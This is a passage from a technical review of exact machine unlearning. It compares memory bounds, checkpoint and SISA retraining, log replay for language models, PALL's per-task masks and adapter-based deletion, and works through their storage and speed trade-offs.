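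A small star number is sufficient for small tickets but not necessary. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe a class that allows every labelling of the first $d$ positions and labels all others negative. Its VC dimension is $d$, so its star number is at least $d$, but its tickets need only a logarithmic number of bits. The learner lists the positions whose examples contradict each other or the class, and stores the first two with their example counts. Each ticket from a listed position gives the counts for that position and the next one. A deletion request that removes every contradiction must include examples from every listed position, so the learner can use the tickets to follow the list to its end. If it can't reach the end, the remaining data still contain a contradiction.

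### At most k deletions

Most of these bounds apply when users can delete a large part of the data. If the learner knows in advance that they will delete at most $k$ examples, the hollow star number $s_\circ$ matters instead. Any dataset that doesn't fit the class contains a subset of at most $s_\circ$ examples that doesn't fit either. We can find such a subset by removing examples for as long as the rest still doesn't fit.

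A single deletion can repair the dataset only if it removes an example from this core. The learner therefore needs to store at most $s_\circ$ examples, namely those whose removal makes everything fit. With two deletions, it considers each example in the core, removes it, finds a new core in what is left and considers each example there. After $k$ steps there are at most $s_\circ^k$ combinations. Storing them takes

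$$O\big(s_\circ^k \, k \log |\mathcal{Z}|\big)$$

bits, which doesn't depend on the number of examples in the dataset.

For thresholds with a million positions and $k = 3$, this is 8 combinations of 3 examples each, or about 500 bits. But the memory grows quickly with $k$. For a million examples, this bound exceeds the size of the raw data once $k$ reaches 16, so the method is useful only when deletions are rare.

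The exponential growth can't be avoided in general, and halfspaces are an example. Their hollow star number is at most $d+2$, so the scheme stores on the order of $d^k$ combinations when $k$ is fixed. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, but they state its exponent inconsistently. Their summary table gives $d^k$ for both models, while their introduction gives $d^{k-1}$ for both. According to their theorems, $d^k$ is correct for the central model, which needs at least about $\binom{d}{k}$ bits, and $d^{k-1}$ is correct for the model with tickets, where the bound is smaller by a factor of $d$, again for fixed $k$.

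The case $d = 4$, $k = 2$ shows where $\binom{d}{k}$ comes from. Suppose the positive examples are at the four corners of a tetrahedron, and the negative examples are at the midpoints of some of its six edges. If a user deletes corners 1 and 2, only corners 3 and 4 remain positive. A halfspace can separate them from all the other midpoints, but not from the midpoint between them. Whether a halfspace fits the remaining examples therefore reveals whether that midpoint was in the dataset. The user could delete any of the six pairs of corners, so the learner must store $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ bits, one for each midpoint.

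The extra factor of $d$ for tickets arises because all these requests delete corners, and there are only $d$ corners, so their tickets can share the information.

With 100 dimensions and up to five deletions, the central bound is about 75 million bits, or 9.4 megabytes. The halfspace itself takes 400 bytes at four bytes per weight. The datasets behind this bound can have about 75 million examples, so the learner again has to store roughly one bit per possible example.

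Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that similar bounds hold for less artificial datasets, in which the examples are independent random draws from a suitable distribution, if users can delete somewhat more of them. The gap between the two classes in the construction is about $1/(2d)$, which isn't extremely small. The researchers think that reducing the memory probably requires a much larger gap, one that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows.

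### From one request to a lifetime of tasks

Both groups study a single training request followed by a single deletion request. Their lower bounds also apply to a learner that handles many requests, because it must also handle this case, but their schemes may not work for such a learner.

Tickets, for example, go out of date. After person 2 leaves, person 5's ticket still lists person 2's example, 12, as the smallest point in the other half. The learner can still process a later request from person 5 if it has kept the encodings from person 2's ticket, but then its own memory grows with the requests. The definition compares only the predictors, so it allows person 5's ticket to keep a trace of the deleted example. Under Ginart and colleagues' stricter reading, in which the stored information must match too, the scheme would fail unless everybody received new tickets.

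The binary search for thresholds handles repeated deletions, since its counts after a deletion are the same as a retrained learner's. But it can't take in new examples, which is the more serious restriction for a continual learner. A new example could show that the current threshold is wrong and send the search to thresholds for which the learner has no counts.

The classes are also far simpler than neural networks. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do prove that, for every class, a central scheme needs at least about as many bits as the VC dimension. Chen and colleagues treat the VC dimension as a rough proxy for the number of parameters in a network. By that measure, this lower bound is about one bit per parameter, less than the network itself takes up.

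These schemes let users delete any set of examples, whereas a user of Liu and colleagues' learner can withdraw only whole tasks. If we treat each example as its own task, the eluder bound becomes about one bit of memory for every two tasks. No known bound shows that an exact learner must store a full network per task, as Liu and colleagues' does, so an exact scheme that uses less memory may still be possible.

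## How do saved training states trade storage for retraining time?

A learner can train one network on everything, rather than isolated copies, and save checkpoints along the way. To delete data, it goes back to a checkpoint from before that data entered training and retrains from there without it. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 review that exact unlearning still typically means retraining from scratch. Starting from a checkpoint can avoid part of that work, and how much depends on when the unwanted data first entered training.

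### What a checkpoint can undo without the old data

Suppose the robot trains a single network on four tasks in order, with the medical treatment as task 2, and saves a checkpoint before each task. If the owner withdraws the treatment, the last checkpoint unaffected by it is the one saved just before task 2. Loading that checkpoint removes what the robot learned about the treatment, but also everything it learned from tasks 3 and 4. The robot would need the data from both tasks to learn them again.

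Without old data, the learner can therefore undo only its latest task exactly. The task before it then becomes the latest, so the owner can withdraw tasks in reverse order but can't withdraw task 2 and keep task 3. Replay buffers for tasks 3 and 4 would let the robot relearn something, but a network trained on a few stored examples doesn't have the same distribution as one trained on the full data.

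| | Isolated copies | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Networks stored for $K$ revocable tasks | $K+1$ | $K+1$ |
| Can a later task build on an earlier revocable one? | No | Yes |
| What the user can withdraw without the old data | Any task | The latest task |
| What remains of four tasks after the user withdraws task 2 | Tasks 1, 3 and 4 | Task 1 |

A checkpoint can also be larger than an isolated copy of the same network, because resuming training exactly requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint can be three times the size of the network.

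The methods below all require the operator to keep the retained data, so they suit a company with a training archive better than the robot. Even with an archive, checkpoints from an ordinary training run help very little, because a network normally goes through its data several times and sees every example in the first pass. In a run with ten passes, a randomly chosen example first appears after about 5% of the training on average, so retraining from a checkpoint saved just before then still means repeating about 95% of the run.

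### How much slicing saves

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, get around this by holding some of the data back. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, splits the data into $S$ shards, as mentioned in the first section, and divides each shard into $R$ slices. A shard's network trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on until it trains on the whole shard. The operator saves the network's state after every stage. The $S$ networks vote on the answer to each question.

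To delete an example from slice $r$, the operator loads the state saved before that slice entered training and repeats stages $r$ to $R$ without the example. The operator must also replace the old states from stage $r$ onwards, because they depend on the deleted example. SISA stores up to $S \times R$ states, including the $S$ finished networks.

The time this saves follows from the cost of each stage. Suppose every stage makes the same number of passes over its data. Stage $i$ works with $i$ slices, so its cost is proportional to $i$, and its share of the whole training cost is $2i/(R(R+1))$. Deleting an example from slice $r$ therefore costs a share of

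$$\sum_{i=r}^{R}\frac{2i}{R(R+1)} = 1-\frac{r(r-1)}{R(R+1)}.$$

If the example is in the last slice, this is $2/(R+1)$, so retraining is $(R+1)/2$ times as fast as without slices. If the example is equally likely to be in any slice, the average value of $r(r-1)$ is $(R^2-1)/3$. The average cost is then $(2R+1)/(3R)$ of a full training run, which makes the average speed-up

$$\frac{3R}{2R+1}.$$

Saved states speed up retraining by a factor of less than 1.5 on average, however many the operator saves. Bourtoule and colleagues derive the same average retraining time and limit, but the summary of their method gives only the best case.

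| Slices, and saved states per shard | Speed-up for the last slice | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 1.49 |

The average speed-up is so low because the late stages take the longest. With 20 slices, the first ten stages take only 26% of the training time, so restarting from the midpoint saves only that 26%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few saved states. Going from 5 slices to 50 requires ten times the storage and raises the average speed-up by about 9%.

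The gain shrinks further if the operator handles several requests together, because retraining has to start from the earliest affected slice. With many slices and $k$ random requests in one shard, the expected saving is about $2/((k+1)(k+2))$ of a training run, which is a third for one request but less than 5% for five.

Slicing doesn't seem to make the network less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sliced and unsliced training reached about the same accuracy when they took the same total time, both on Purchase, a shopping dataset, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also argue that the storage is cheap. At the prices they list, a gigabyte of cloud storage costs between 2.3 and 5.8 cents a month, while the cheapest graphics processor rents for between 25 and 90 cents an hour.

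For the 45-megabyte ResNet-18 from the earlier sections, SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices stores 1,000 states, or 45 gigabytes of weights. At 2.6 cents per gigabyte a month, the states that exist only because of slicing cost about $1.15 a month, the same as 4.6 hours on a processor that costs 25 cents an hour. Slicing saves about a third of the retraining time, so it pays for itself once the operator would otherwise spend about 14 hours a month retraining shards. With a 2-gigabyte network, the same states would cost about $51 a month and slicing would break even at roughly 600 hours, though a larger network also takes longer to retrain.

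Bourtoule and colleagues add that developers already save checkpoints regularly, so slicing may require little more than changing the order of the data. This is only partly convincing, because a developer who saves checkpoints in case of a crash can overwrite the old ones, whereas SISA must keep all of them for as long as anyone may ask for a deletion.

### Sharding saves more time but weakens the networks

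Sharding gives a much larger speed-up than slicing, for much less storage. With $S$ shards, a single deletion affects only one network, which is trained on $1/S$ of the data, so retraining is $S$ times as fast. Storing 20 networks makes retraining 20 times as fast if they come from 20 unsliced shards, but only 1.46 times as fast on average if they come from one shard with 20 slices.

The advantage lasts only while few shards need retraining. If $k$ requests arrive together and each is equally likely to affect any shard, the share of the data in affected shards is

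$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k.$$

If deletion requests fall on 20 shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 34% after 8 requests and 95% after 60. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues find that the speed-up disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on Purchase and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on SVHN. By the formula above, sharding alone should give speed-ups of about 3.0 and 1.7. Slicing would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5, but it requires 50 times as many saved states.

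Sharding lowers accuracy because each network learns from less data. On Purchase and SVHN, the loss was less than 2 percentage points in this setup. With more than 20 shards, the loss exceeded 5 points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network trained on the full dataset had the right class among its top five guesses 92.87% of the time, and SISA's accuracy was 16.14 points lower on average. Averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the loss to 11.77 points.

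Accuracy falls less if the networks are pretrained. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, and lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy. The forgetting guarantee then covers only CIFAR-100, because deleting an ImageNet photograph would mean retraining the network that all ten shards start from.

Knowing who is likely to request deletion can also reduce retraining. In one simulation, users came from three countries, one of which had far more requests per person. Grouping users by how likely they were to request deletion reduced the expected amount of retraining, but the shards became unequal in size and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. An operator could also bring slicing closer to its best case by putting the data most likely to be deleted into the last slice.

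Each of the robot's isolated copies is in effect a shard that holds one task. The user withdraws a whole shard at a time, so nothing needs retraining.

### Saving the weights after every step

In *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021), the learner saves its weights after every training step, along with a list of the examples it used in that step. Most deletions then need no retraining.

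In the simpler algorithm, each of $T$ steps uses a random batch of $m$ examples out of $n$. When a user deletes an example, the learner checks whether any batch contained it. If none did, the learner keeps its model. Forgetting is still exact in this case because batches that avoid the deleted example have the same distribution as batches drawn from the remaining $n-1$. Otherwise, the learner goes back to the first step whose batch contained the example, draws a new batch and continues from there.

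Saving a model's $d$ weights at each of $T$ training steps takes space proportional to $dT$. For a model with a million four-byte weights, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 10 examples, the saved weights take 4 gigabytes, while the lists of examples take about 40 kilobytes. Training draws only 10,000 examples from a dataset of a million, so a randomly chosen example has about a 1% chance of having been used.

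Ullah and colleagues point out that this learner can work without the saved weights. Its memory use is then proportional to $Tm + d$, or about 4 megabytes here, but it must retrain in full whenever the check fails. Storing the weights in the example takes 4 gigabytes and saves about half a training run on about one request in a hundred, an average of 0.5% of a run per request. Their upper bound on the total running time is the same with or without the saved weights, because it assumes full retraining after every failure.

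Deletion takes little computation here because the learner leaves most of its data unused. If it uses a fraction $\rho$ of the dataset, the bound on its error scales as $1/\sqrt{\rho n}$, so using 1% of the data makes the bound ten times as large as using all of it. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar approach as a baseline, training a single network on only one shard of the data. This baseline requires even less retraining than SISA but is less accurate.

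The other algorithm from Ullah and colleagues can sometimes keep its weights even if it used the deleted example. It adds Gaussian noise to every training step. After a deletion request, it goes through the steps that used the example, replaces the example with another random one and recalculates the gradient. It then compares the likelihood of the saved noisy step under the old and new gradients. If the step is at least as likely under the new gradient, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the step with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. If it rejects a step, it replaces that step with its mirror image, which has the right distribution, and retrains from there.

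This learner needs the saved weights to work out what the deleted example contributed to the gradient at each step. The accuracy and running-time results are for smooth convex problems such as logistic regression. The deletion method also works for neural networks, where the update is still exact but the accuracy has to be measured.

Neither algorithm helps much with deleting a whole task. If a task makes up 1% of the million examples, the 10,000 examples used in training will include about 100 from that task, so the simpler algorithm's check is almost certain to fail. The space figures also leave out the dataset, which the learner needs for retraining.

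### Saving layers instead of whole networks

The saved states can be much smaller if the operator trains only adapters. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 has 1/64 as many values as the full matrix.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* uses such adapters in a variant of SISA called S³T. In stage 1, S³T trains the adapters in the network's last layers on slice 1. In stage 2, it freezes those adapters and trains the ones in the preceding layers on slices 1 and 2, and it continues this way toward the first layers. If a user deletes something from slice 3, the operator zeroes the adapters from stage 3 onwards and keeps those from stages 1 and 2, which were not trained on slice 3. One file with all the adapters replaces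 the $L$ checkpoints that SISA would need for $L$ slices.

Training in stages had little effect on accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama2-13B scored 51.6% with S³T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the number of slices is limited because each one needs its own layers, and performance dropped when there were too many.

S³T does not retrain after each deletion, so it also loses what it learned from some of the retained data. If the slices were trained in the order (1,2,3,4), deleting one example from slice 1 makes all the adapters unusable. To limit this loss, the operator trains one version for each rotation of the slice order. With four slices, the orders are (1,2,3,4), (4,1,2,3), (3,4,1,2) and (2,3,4,1). After a deletion from slice 1, the operator can switch to the (2,3,4,1) version and use everything it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4.

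These versions use up the storage that S³T saved. With four rotations, S³T stores four sets of adapters per shard, as many as a version of SISA that also saves only adapters, at four checkpoints. But S³T can handle more deletion requests before retraining with the same number of sets. In the paper's setup of five shards with four slices each, an operator who never retrains runs out of working SISA models once requests have affected the first slice of every shard. If each request is equally likely to affect any of the 20 slices, this takes about 46 requests on average. S³T with all four rotations runs out only once requests have affected all 20 slices, which takes about 72 on average.

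The surviving models are also better. After three random requests in a shard with four slices, the chance that a model trained on at least two slices survives is 44% with the four rotations and 12.5% with one fixed order. Storing more than $L$ versions doesn't postpone the point at which every version fails, but it can improve the models that survive until then. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 requests, S³T cut deletion time by a factor of 2.8 compared with SISA and by a factor of 25 compared with retraining after every request.

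This doesn't meet the first section's definition of exact unlearning, although the paper calls it that. The remaining adapters don't depend on the deleted data, which is a strong guarantee. But a system trained from scratch on the retained data would have a full set of adapters, so anyone who sees the zeroed ones can tell that data was deleted. SISA avoids this problem by retraining.

Each adapter in S³T also depends on the earlier ones, as checkpoints in a series do. The stage 3 adapters were trained with those from stages 1 and 2 in place, on data from slices 1 to 3. If the slices were the robot's tasks, withdrawing task 2 would still mean losing tasks 3 and 4.

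### Replaying a training run from a log

An operator can also save fewer states and record how to recreate the missing ones. *Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) does this for language models. During training, the system writes a 32-byte record for every small batch. The record contains the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, a short tag for the examples in the batch and a few values for detecting errors. A separate list gives the examples in order.

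For Pythia 2.8B, an openly released language model with 2.8 billion weights, the run's log had 20,256 records. Together with the list of examples, they took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for the starting checkpoint. The log specifies what to do at each step, but the operator still needs a clean state to start from, the retained data, and the same hardware and software.

The starting checkpoint is also smaller than later ones would be. It takes about four bytes per weight, so it can't include AdamW's two running averages, presumably because these don't exist before the first step. A later checkpoint at the same precision would take about 33 gigabytes. For a smaller Pythia model, X saved a checkpoint every 250 steps in a run of 1,266 steps. On that schedule, the large model's checkpoints would total almost 180 gigabytes, over 40,000 times the size of the log.

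To delete examples, the operator removes them from the data and replays the log from the last checkpoint before their first use. Every batch keeps its place in the schedule, and the system replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has a weight of zero. The loss is a sum over examples rather than an average, so a dummy doesn't change how much the others count. If a step has no retained examples, the system skips the update, because AdamW can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

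X first replayed each training run without deleting anything and compared the result with the original. X then replayed the run with deletions and compared the result with a separate reference run that started from the same checkpoint and gave the deleted examples zero weight.

| Model | Values compared | Replay without deletion | Replay with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | Identical | Identical for four different sets of examples |
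| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | Identical | Identical for a random 5% of examples |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,498,482,688 | Identical | Identical for 400 of 4,000 examples |

Every bit of every value in the replay matched the reference run, and so did the optimizer's state. This is impressive for networks of this size, since even adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result. But the replay and the reference run shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error that affected both. X also tested only one deletion request per run, and all the runs used a single graphics processor. Larger models train on many processors at once, which makes it harder to keep the order of calculations fixed.

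The replay exactly reproduces a training procedure that leaves deleted examples as empty slots. Ordinary retraining would fill those slots with other examples. When X packed the retained examples into new batches, the smaller Pythia model ended up with different weights in all four tests. An operator who accepts the empty-slot standard has to say so in advance and have the log in place before anyone asks for a deletion.

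Replay also saves little time if the deleted examples are spread over the run. Suppose training makes one pass over the data and the operator has a checkpoint just before the first deleted example. For $m$ randomly placed examples, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

If the deleted examples are spread at random through the run, the share of training to repeat is on average 50% for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.9% for the 1,013 in the test with Pythia 2.8B. The replay in that test took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When X deleted 1% of the smaller model's examples from late in the run, restarting from a checkpoint at step 750 meant repeating only 41% of the steps.

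A withdrawn task is usually a single block in a continual learner's history, so the operator could restore the checkpoint just before it and replay only what came later. For the robot, that would require recordings of all the later lessons. Even after the owner had deleted the content of the treatment lessons, the log would still list them in their original places. X suggests replacing the examples' names with coded markers, but the technician could still count the deleted lessons.

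## Can several revocable tasks share one network?

Isolated copies and checkpoints both require storing about one network per revocable task, although a single task rarely needs a whole network. Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning (PALL), a method by Özdenizci and colleagues, fits all the tasks into one network and treats every task as revocable. It stores a single set of weights and, for each task, a mask of ones and zeros that marks the weights the task uses.

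### How PALL learns and deletes a task

To answer a question about task $t$, the learner switches off every weight outside the mask $m_t$. It therefore needs the identity of the task, as Liu and colleagues' learner does.

When a new task arrives, the learner gives every weight a trainable score. In each layer, the mask keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of weights with the largest scores, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the task uses a tenth of each layer. The learner adjusts the scores and the weights together, but it changes only weights that no current task uses:

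$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} \odot (1 - M).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M$ has a one for every weight in an existing mask. New tasks can't damage old ones because the old tasks' weights stay frozen. The scores cover all the weights, so a new task can still include frozen ones in its mask. A robot learning to reorder pills could reuse what it learned from sorting them, which it couldn't do with isolated copies.

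After training, the learner keeps the mask, discards the scores and resets all the unused weights to new random values, because some of those weights were in the mask for part of the training and may have picked up information about the task. The learner also stores a few random examples with the network's outputs on them.

If the user withdraws the task, the learner resets the weights it trained on that task to new random values and deletes the mask and the examples. Later tasks may have reused some of these weights, so the learner retrains them briefly (50 steps in the main experiments) on the later tasks' buffers, using both labels and stored outputs, as in DER++. This repair changed between 1% and 4% of the network on average and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.24% to 72.35%.

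Repairs complicate later deletions. Suppose tasks 2 and 3 both reuse a weight from task 1, and the user withdraws task 1 and then task 3. The learner has to reset the weight a second time, because task 3's examples helped to repair it after the first withdrawal. But the printed procedure rehearses only tasks that came after the deleted one, so task 2 would be left with a random weight. An implementation needs to record which buffers it used for each repair and rehearse every task that still uses the weight.

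### Accuracy and training time

Özdenizci and colleagues tested PALL on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks. The longest uses TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers made three deletion requests at random points in each sequence and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table gives percent accuracy on the remaining tasks, with $\alpha = 1/T$ for $T$ tasks.

| Learner | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | TinyImageNet, 20 tasks |
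|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full networks | 95.19 | 73.22 | 61.69 |
| PALL | 94.34 | 72.35 | 62.14 |
| PackNet | 94.77 | 75.01 | 60.50 |
| Winning SubNetworks (WSN) | 94.15 | 73.64 | 63.67 |
| DER++ | 92.04 | 66.84 | 46.50 |

PALL's accuracy is within one percentage point of that of separate networks on every benchmark. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it reached 72.50% on CIFAR-100. PackNet and WSN also use masks, but when asked to delete a task, they discard only its mask and leave the trained weights in place.

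DER++ was more accurate than the exact method in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but here it is much less accurate, probably because these sequences are longer and DER++ keeps changing weights that old tasks need. On 20 tasks, freezing those weights raises accuracy by more than 15 points.

The masks slow training on some networks. One pass over a CIFAR-10 task took 33.1 seconds with PALL and 3.2 seconds with an ordinary ResNet-18. On the small vision transformer used for TinyImageNet, the slowdown was smaller, from 2.7 seconds to 3.1.

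Frequent deletions also reduce accuracy, because each deletion replaces weights trained on full datasets with weights repaired on a few examples. In a sequence of 100 TinyImageNet tasks with $\alpha = 0.025$, accuracy fell from 86.11% with three deletions to 79.77% with fifty. With separate networks, accuracy stayed at about 87%.

### How much memory the masks save

Suppose the network has $d$ weights of 32 bits each. Separate networks for $T$ tasks take up $32dT$ bits. PALL needs $32d$ bits for the weights and $d$ bits for each mask, so the saving is

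$$\frac{32\,d\,T}{32\,d + d\,T} = \frac{32\,T}{32 + T}.$$

The published model sizes agree closely with this formula:

| Tasks | Separate networks (MB) | PALL (MB) | Saving from these sizes | Saving from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 212.95 | 49.24 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 | 813.0 | 106.70 | 7.6 times | 7.6 times |
| 20 | 412.6 | 34.41 | 12.0 times | 12.3 times |
| 100 | 2,063 | 89.53 | 23.0 times | 24.2 times |

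The last two rows fall slightly short because the transformer also keeps a few full-precision weights for each task.

Sharing a network always saves less than a factor of 32 in storage, because each mask takes up 1/32 as much space as a full network with 32-bit weights. At 32 tasks, the masks together are as large as the weights, and the saving is a factor of 16. With 16-bit weights, which are common in language models, the limit drops to 16. At that precision, each mask for the 2-gigabyte network from the first section would take 125 megabytes, so ten revocable tasks would need 3.25 gigabytes instead of 20.

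The network's size is fixed, but the learner's storage still grows with every task. Compression would slow this growth, since most of each mask is zeros. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a mask contains at most about 0.29 bits of information per weight, so compression would raise the limit to around 110 times.

These sizes cover only what the learner needs to answer questions. Özdenizci and colleagues leave out the replay buffer, which separate networks don't need. For TinyImageNet, the buffer holds 1,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, which take up about 12 megabytes, a third of the model's size. Including the buffer makes the memory saving for 20 tasks about 9-fold rather than 12-fold.

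The network can also run out of free weights. Later tasks can then only choose among frozen weights until a deletion releases some. Vahedifar and colleagues note that mask-based methods can freeze the whole network as the number of tasks increases.

### Does resetting the weights delete a task exactly?

As the first section explained, Özdenizci and colleagues define exact deletion by comparison with a learner that never saw the task. But they say PALL qualifies because none of its remaining weights was trained on the deleted data, which is a different criterion. PALL meets it, but a weight can depend on data it was never trained on. The objection that follows is an argument from the definition, not an experimental result.

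Suppose a model multiplies its input by the sum of two weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Task 1 needs a factor of 3 and uses only the first weight, so the learner sets $w_1 = 3$. Task 2 needs a factor of 5, so the learner reuses the frozen $w_1$ and trains the second weight to $w_2 = 2$. When the user withdraws task 1, the learner resets $w_1$ to a random value, say 0.4. Anyone who knows that task 2 needs a factor of 5 can still subtract $w_2 = 2$ and recover the deleted value of 3.

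The repair makes this worse. It can change only $w_1$, and the model gets task 2's examples right only when $w_1$ is 3. Running the repair until the error is gone therefore restores the deleted weight exactly, even though the repair uses no examples from task 1. A learner that had never seen task 1 could have reached 5 with many other pairs of weights.

In a network with millions of weights, the repair has many possible solutions, so it needn't return to the old one. But the later tasks still depend on the deleted task, because the learner trained their weights while the deleted task's weights were switched on. It also chose their masks partly by how well each weight worked with the deleted task's weights. If the treatment had never been a task, the robot would probably have picked different weights for everything it learned afterwards.

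The deleted task also influences the stored outputs, because the network computed them with that task's weights in place. The repair then trains the network to reproduce those outputs. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, which uses an earlier version of the network as a teacher. They remove the deleted classes from the teacher's outputs, but note that its outputs for the remaining classes still reflect the deleted data. PALL could avoid this source of influence by repairing the network with labels alone, which gave 71.98% accuracy on CIFAR-100 instead of 72.35% when Özdenizci and colleagues tried it. The weights and masks of later tasks are harder to fix, since the learner would have to relearn those tasks without their data.

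Even a repair that leaked nothing would produce the wrong distribution, because a few stored examples can't replace the full datasets. Checkpoints have the same problem.

Özdenizci and colleagues checked whether the repaired weights returned to their old values and reported that they did not. For the two ResNets, the average difference was about 0.002. A freshly drawn weight in these networks is typically several times larger, so the figure probably measures how far the repaired weights were from their reset values, not their old ones. Even a repaired weight that differs from its old value can still depend on the deleted data.

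The PALL paper's discussion doesn't address this indirect influence. It says the guarantee required redrawing the scores and unused weights, and it suggests adding differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example, for stricter protection of individual examples. The paper leaves privacy audits of inexact methods to future work and doesn't audit PALL. Its results table lists "Exact" for PALL where other methods have an accuracy on deleted tasks.

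PALL does delete the most recent task exactly, because no later task has built on it. Resetting that task's weights returns the learner to the distribution it had before learning the task. For earlier tasks, PALL is better described as approximate unlearning without a proven bound. Nobody has shown that an attacker could extract much from what remains, and there may be very little to extract, but the robot's owner would have no guarantee of that.

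### Subnetworks that share nothing

The problem goes away if each task has its own weights and never reuses another task's. Özdenizci and colleagues tested this by dividing one network among 40 or 100 TinyImageNet tasks. With 100 tasks, each gets about 54,000 weights. The learner chose each task's weights either at random or, as PALL does, with trainable scores. The results are averages over ten seeds with three deletions.

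| Learner | 40 tasks, 5 classes each (%) | 100 tasks, 2 classes each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full networks | 71.76 | 86.80 |
| PALL, $\alpha = 0.025$ | 72.07 | 86.11 |
| Isolated subnetworks, chosen positions | 71.19 | 83.75 |
| Isolated subnetworks, random positions | 70.30 | 80.70 |

Isolated subnetworks with chosen positions are 0.9 points less accurate than PALL at 40 tasks and 2.4 points less accurate at 100. But they need no replay buffer or repairs, and deleting one task doesn't affect the others.

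Chosen positions can still leave a small trace of a task's data. Task 2 can use only the positions left over from task 1, so its mask depends slightly on task 1's data. Random positions fixed in advance avoid this, as long as each task's positions don't depend on which other tasks the user teaches. This strict version is 1.5 points less accurate than separate full networks at 40 tasks and 6.1 points less accurate at 100.

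Isolated subnetworks also need less storage than PALL. No weight belongs to more than one task, so a single label per weight can replace all the masks. For 100 tasks a label takes 7 bits, which brings the total to 39 bits per weight, compared with 132 for PALL. If the subnetworks' positions are chosen at random, the learner can regenerate them from a seed and doesn't need labels. It is then storing 100 small models, each a hundredth the size of the original. Much of the apparent saving over separate full networks arises because two-class tasks don't need 5.4 million weights each.

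### Separate adapters on a frozen model

The small subnetworks lose accuracy partly because each starts from random weights. They could safely share weights that were not learned from any revocable task, and a large pretrained model provides billions of these. If the developer freezes this model and gives each revocable task its own adapter, deleting that adapter forgets the task exactly, for the same reason as with Liu and colleagues' copies, provided that no other adapter learns from the task.

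If an adapter is a fraction $a$ of the model's size, a model with one adapter for each of $T$ tasks takes up as much space as $1 + aT$ models. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained 21 adapters, one per website, for each of several language models with about 7 billion weights. They report that an adapter is less than 0.1% of the model's size, but their settings for Llama-2-7B give about 160 million weights, or 2.4%. Even at 2.4%, the model and all 21 adapters together take up only about as much space as one and a half models.

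To delete a few documents, the operator retrains the adapter for that website on its remaining documents. Fleshman and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the deleted documents, Llama-2's perplexity rose from 1.8 to 11.9.

The system also has to choose the right adapter for each question. Fleshman and colleagues use a small statistical model that picked the correct adapter for 81% of the test documents with Llama-2. Averaging the three most likely adapters raised perplexity from 2.4 to 25.8. The selection model is fitted to samples from every website, so the operator must also refit it for an exact deletion. Refitting takes little computing time but requires keeping samples from the other websites, or summaries of those samples. Fleshman and colleagues point out that an earlier method, AdapterFusion, makes removal difficult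 because it trains a component that combines the adapters and depends on all of them.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea with much larger modules. Each data owner trains a set of full feed-forward layers alongside a frozen public model, without seeing the other owners' data or modules. A router selects which modules process each piece of text. The router has a separate row of numbers for each module, so the operator can remove a module by deleting it and its row. The combined model, with up to 37 billion weights, scored 41% higher than the public model on average across 31 tests.

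The modules and their rows are independent of one another unless the operator takes the optional last step of tuning all the rows together on public texts that resemble the owners' private data. One owner's data can then affect the other owners' rows, so removing that data exactly would also require repeating the tuning without that owner.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) stores only 2 to 5 megabytes per user, so a thousand users would take up 2 to 5 gigabytes. Each user has a directory with a very small adapter, preferences about which shared adapters to use, and vectors that adjust the style of the answers. The small adapter limits how much the system can learn about each person, and the researchers tested the system with only four invented users.

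They also checked whether the model returned to its normal behaviour without a user's directory. The check passed in 82% of cases for one language model and 89% for the other. Both sides of the comparison use the same weights, so the failures most likely come from randomness in text generation. A looser threshold raised the pass rates to 97% and 99% with no change to the deletion, so the test mainly shows how noisy the outputs are. The system also logs the time of every deletion, which reveals that something was deleted.

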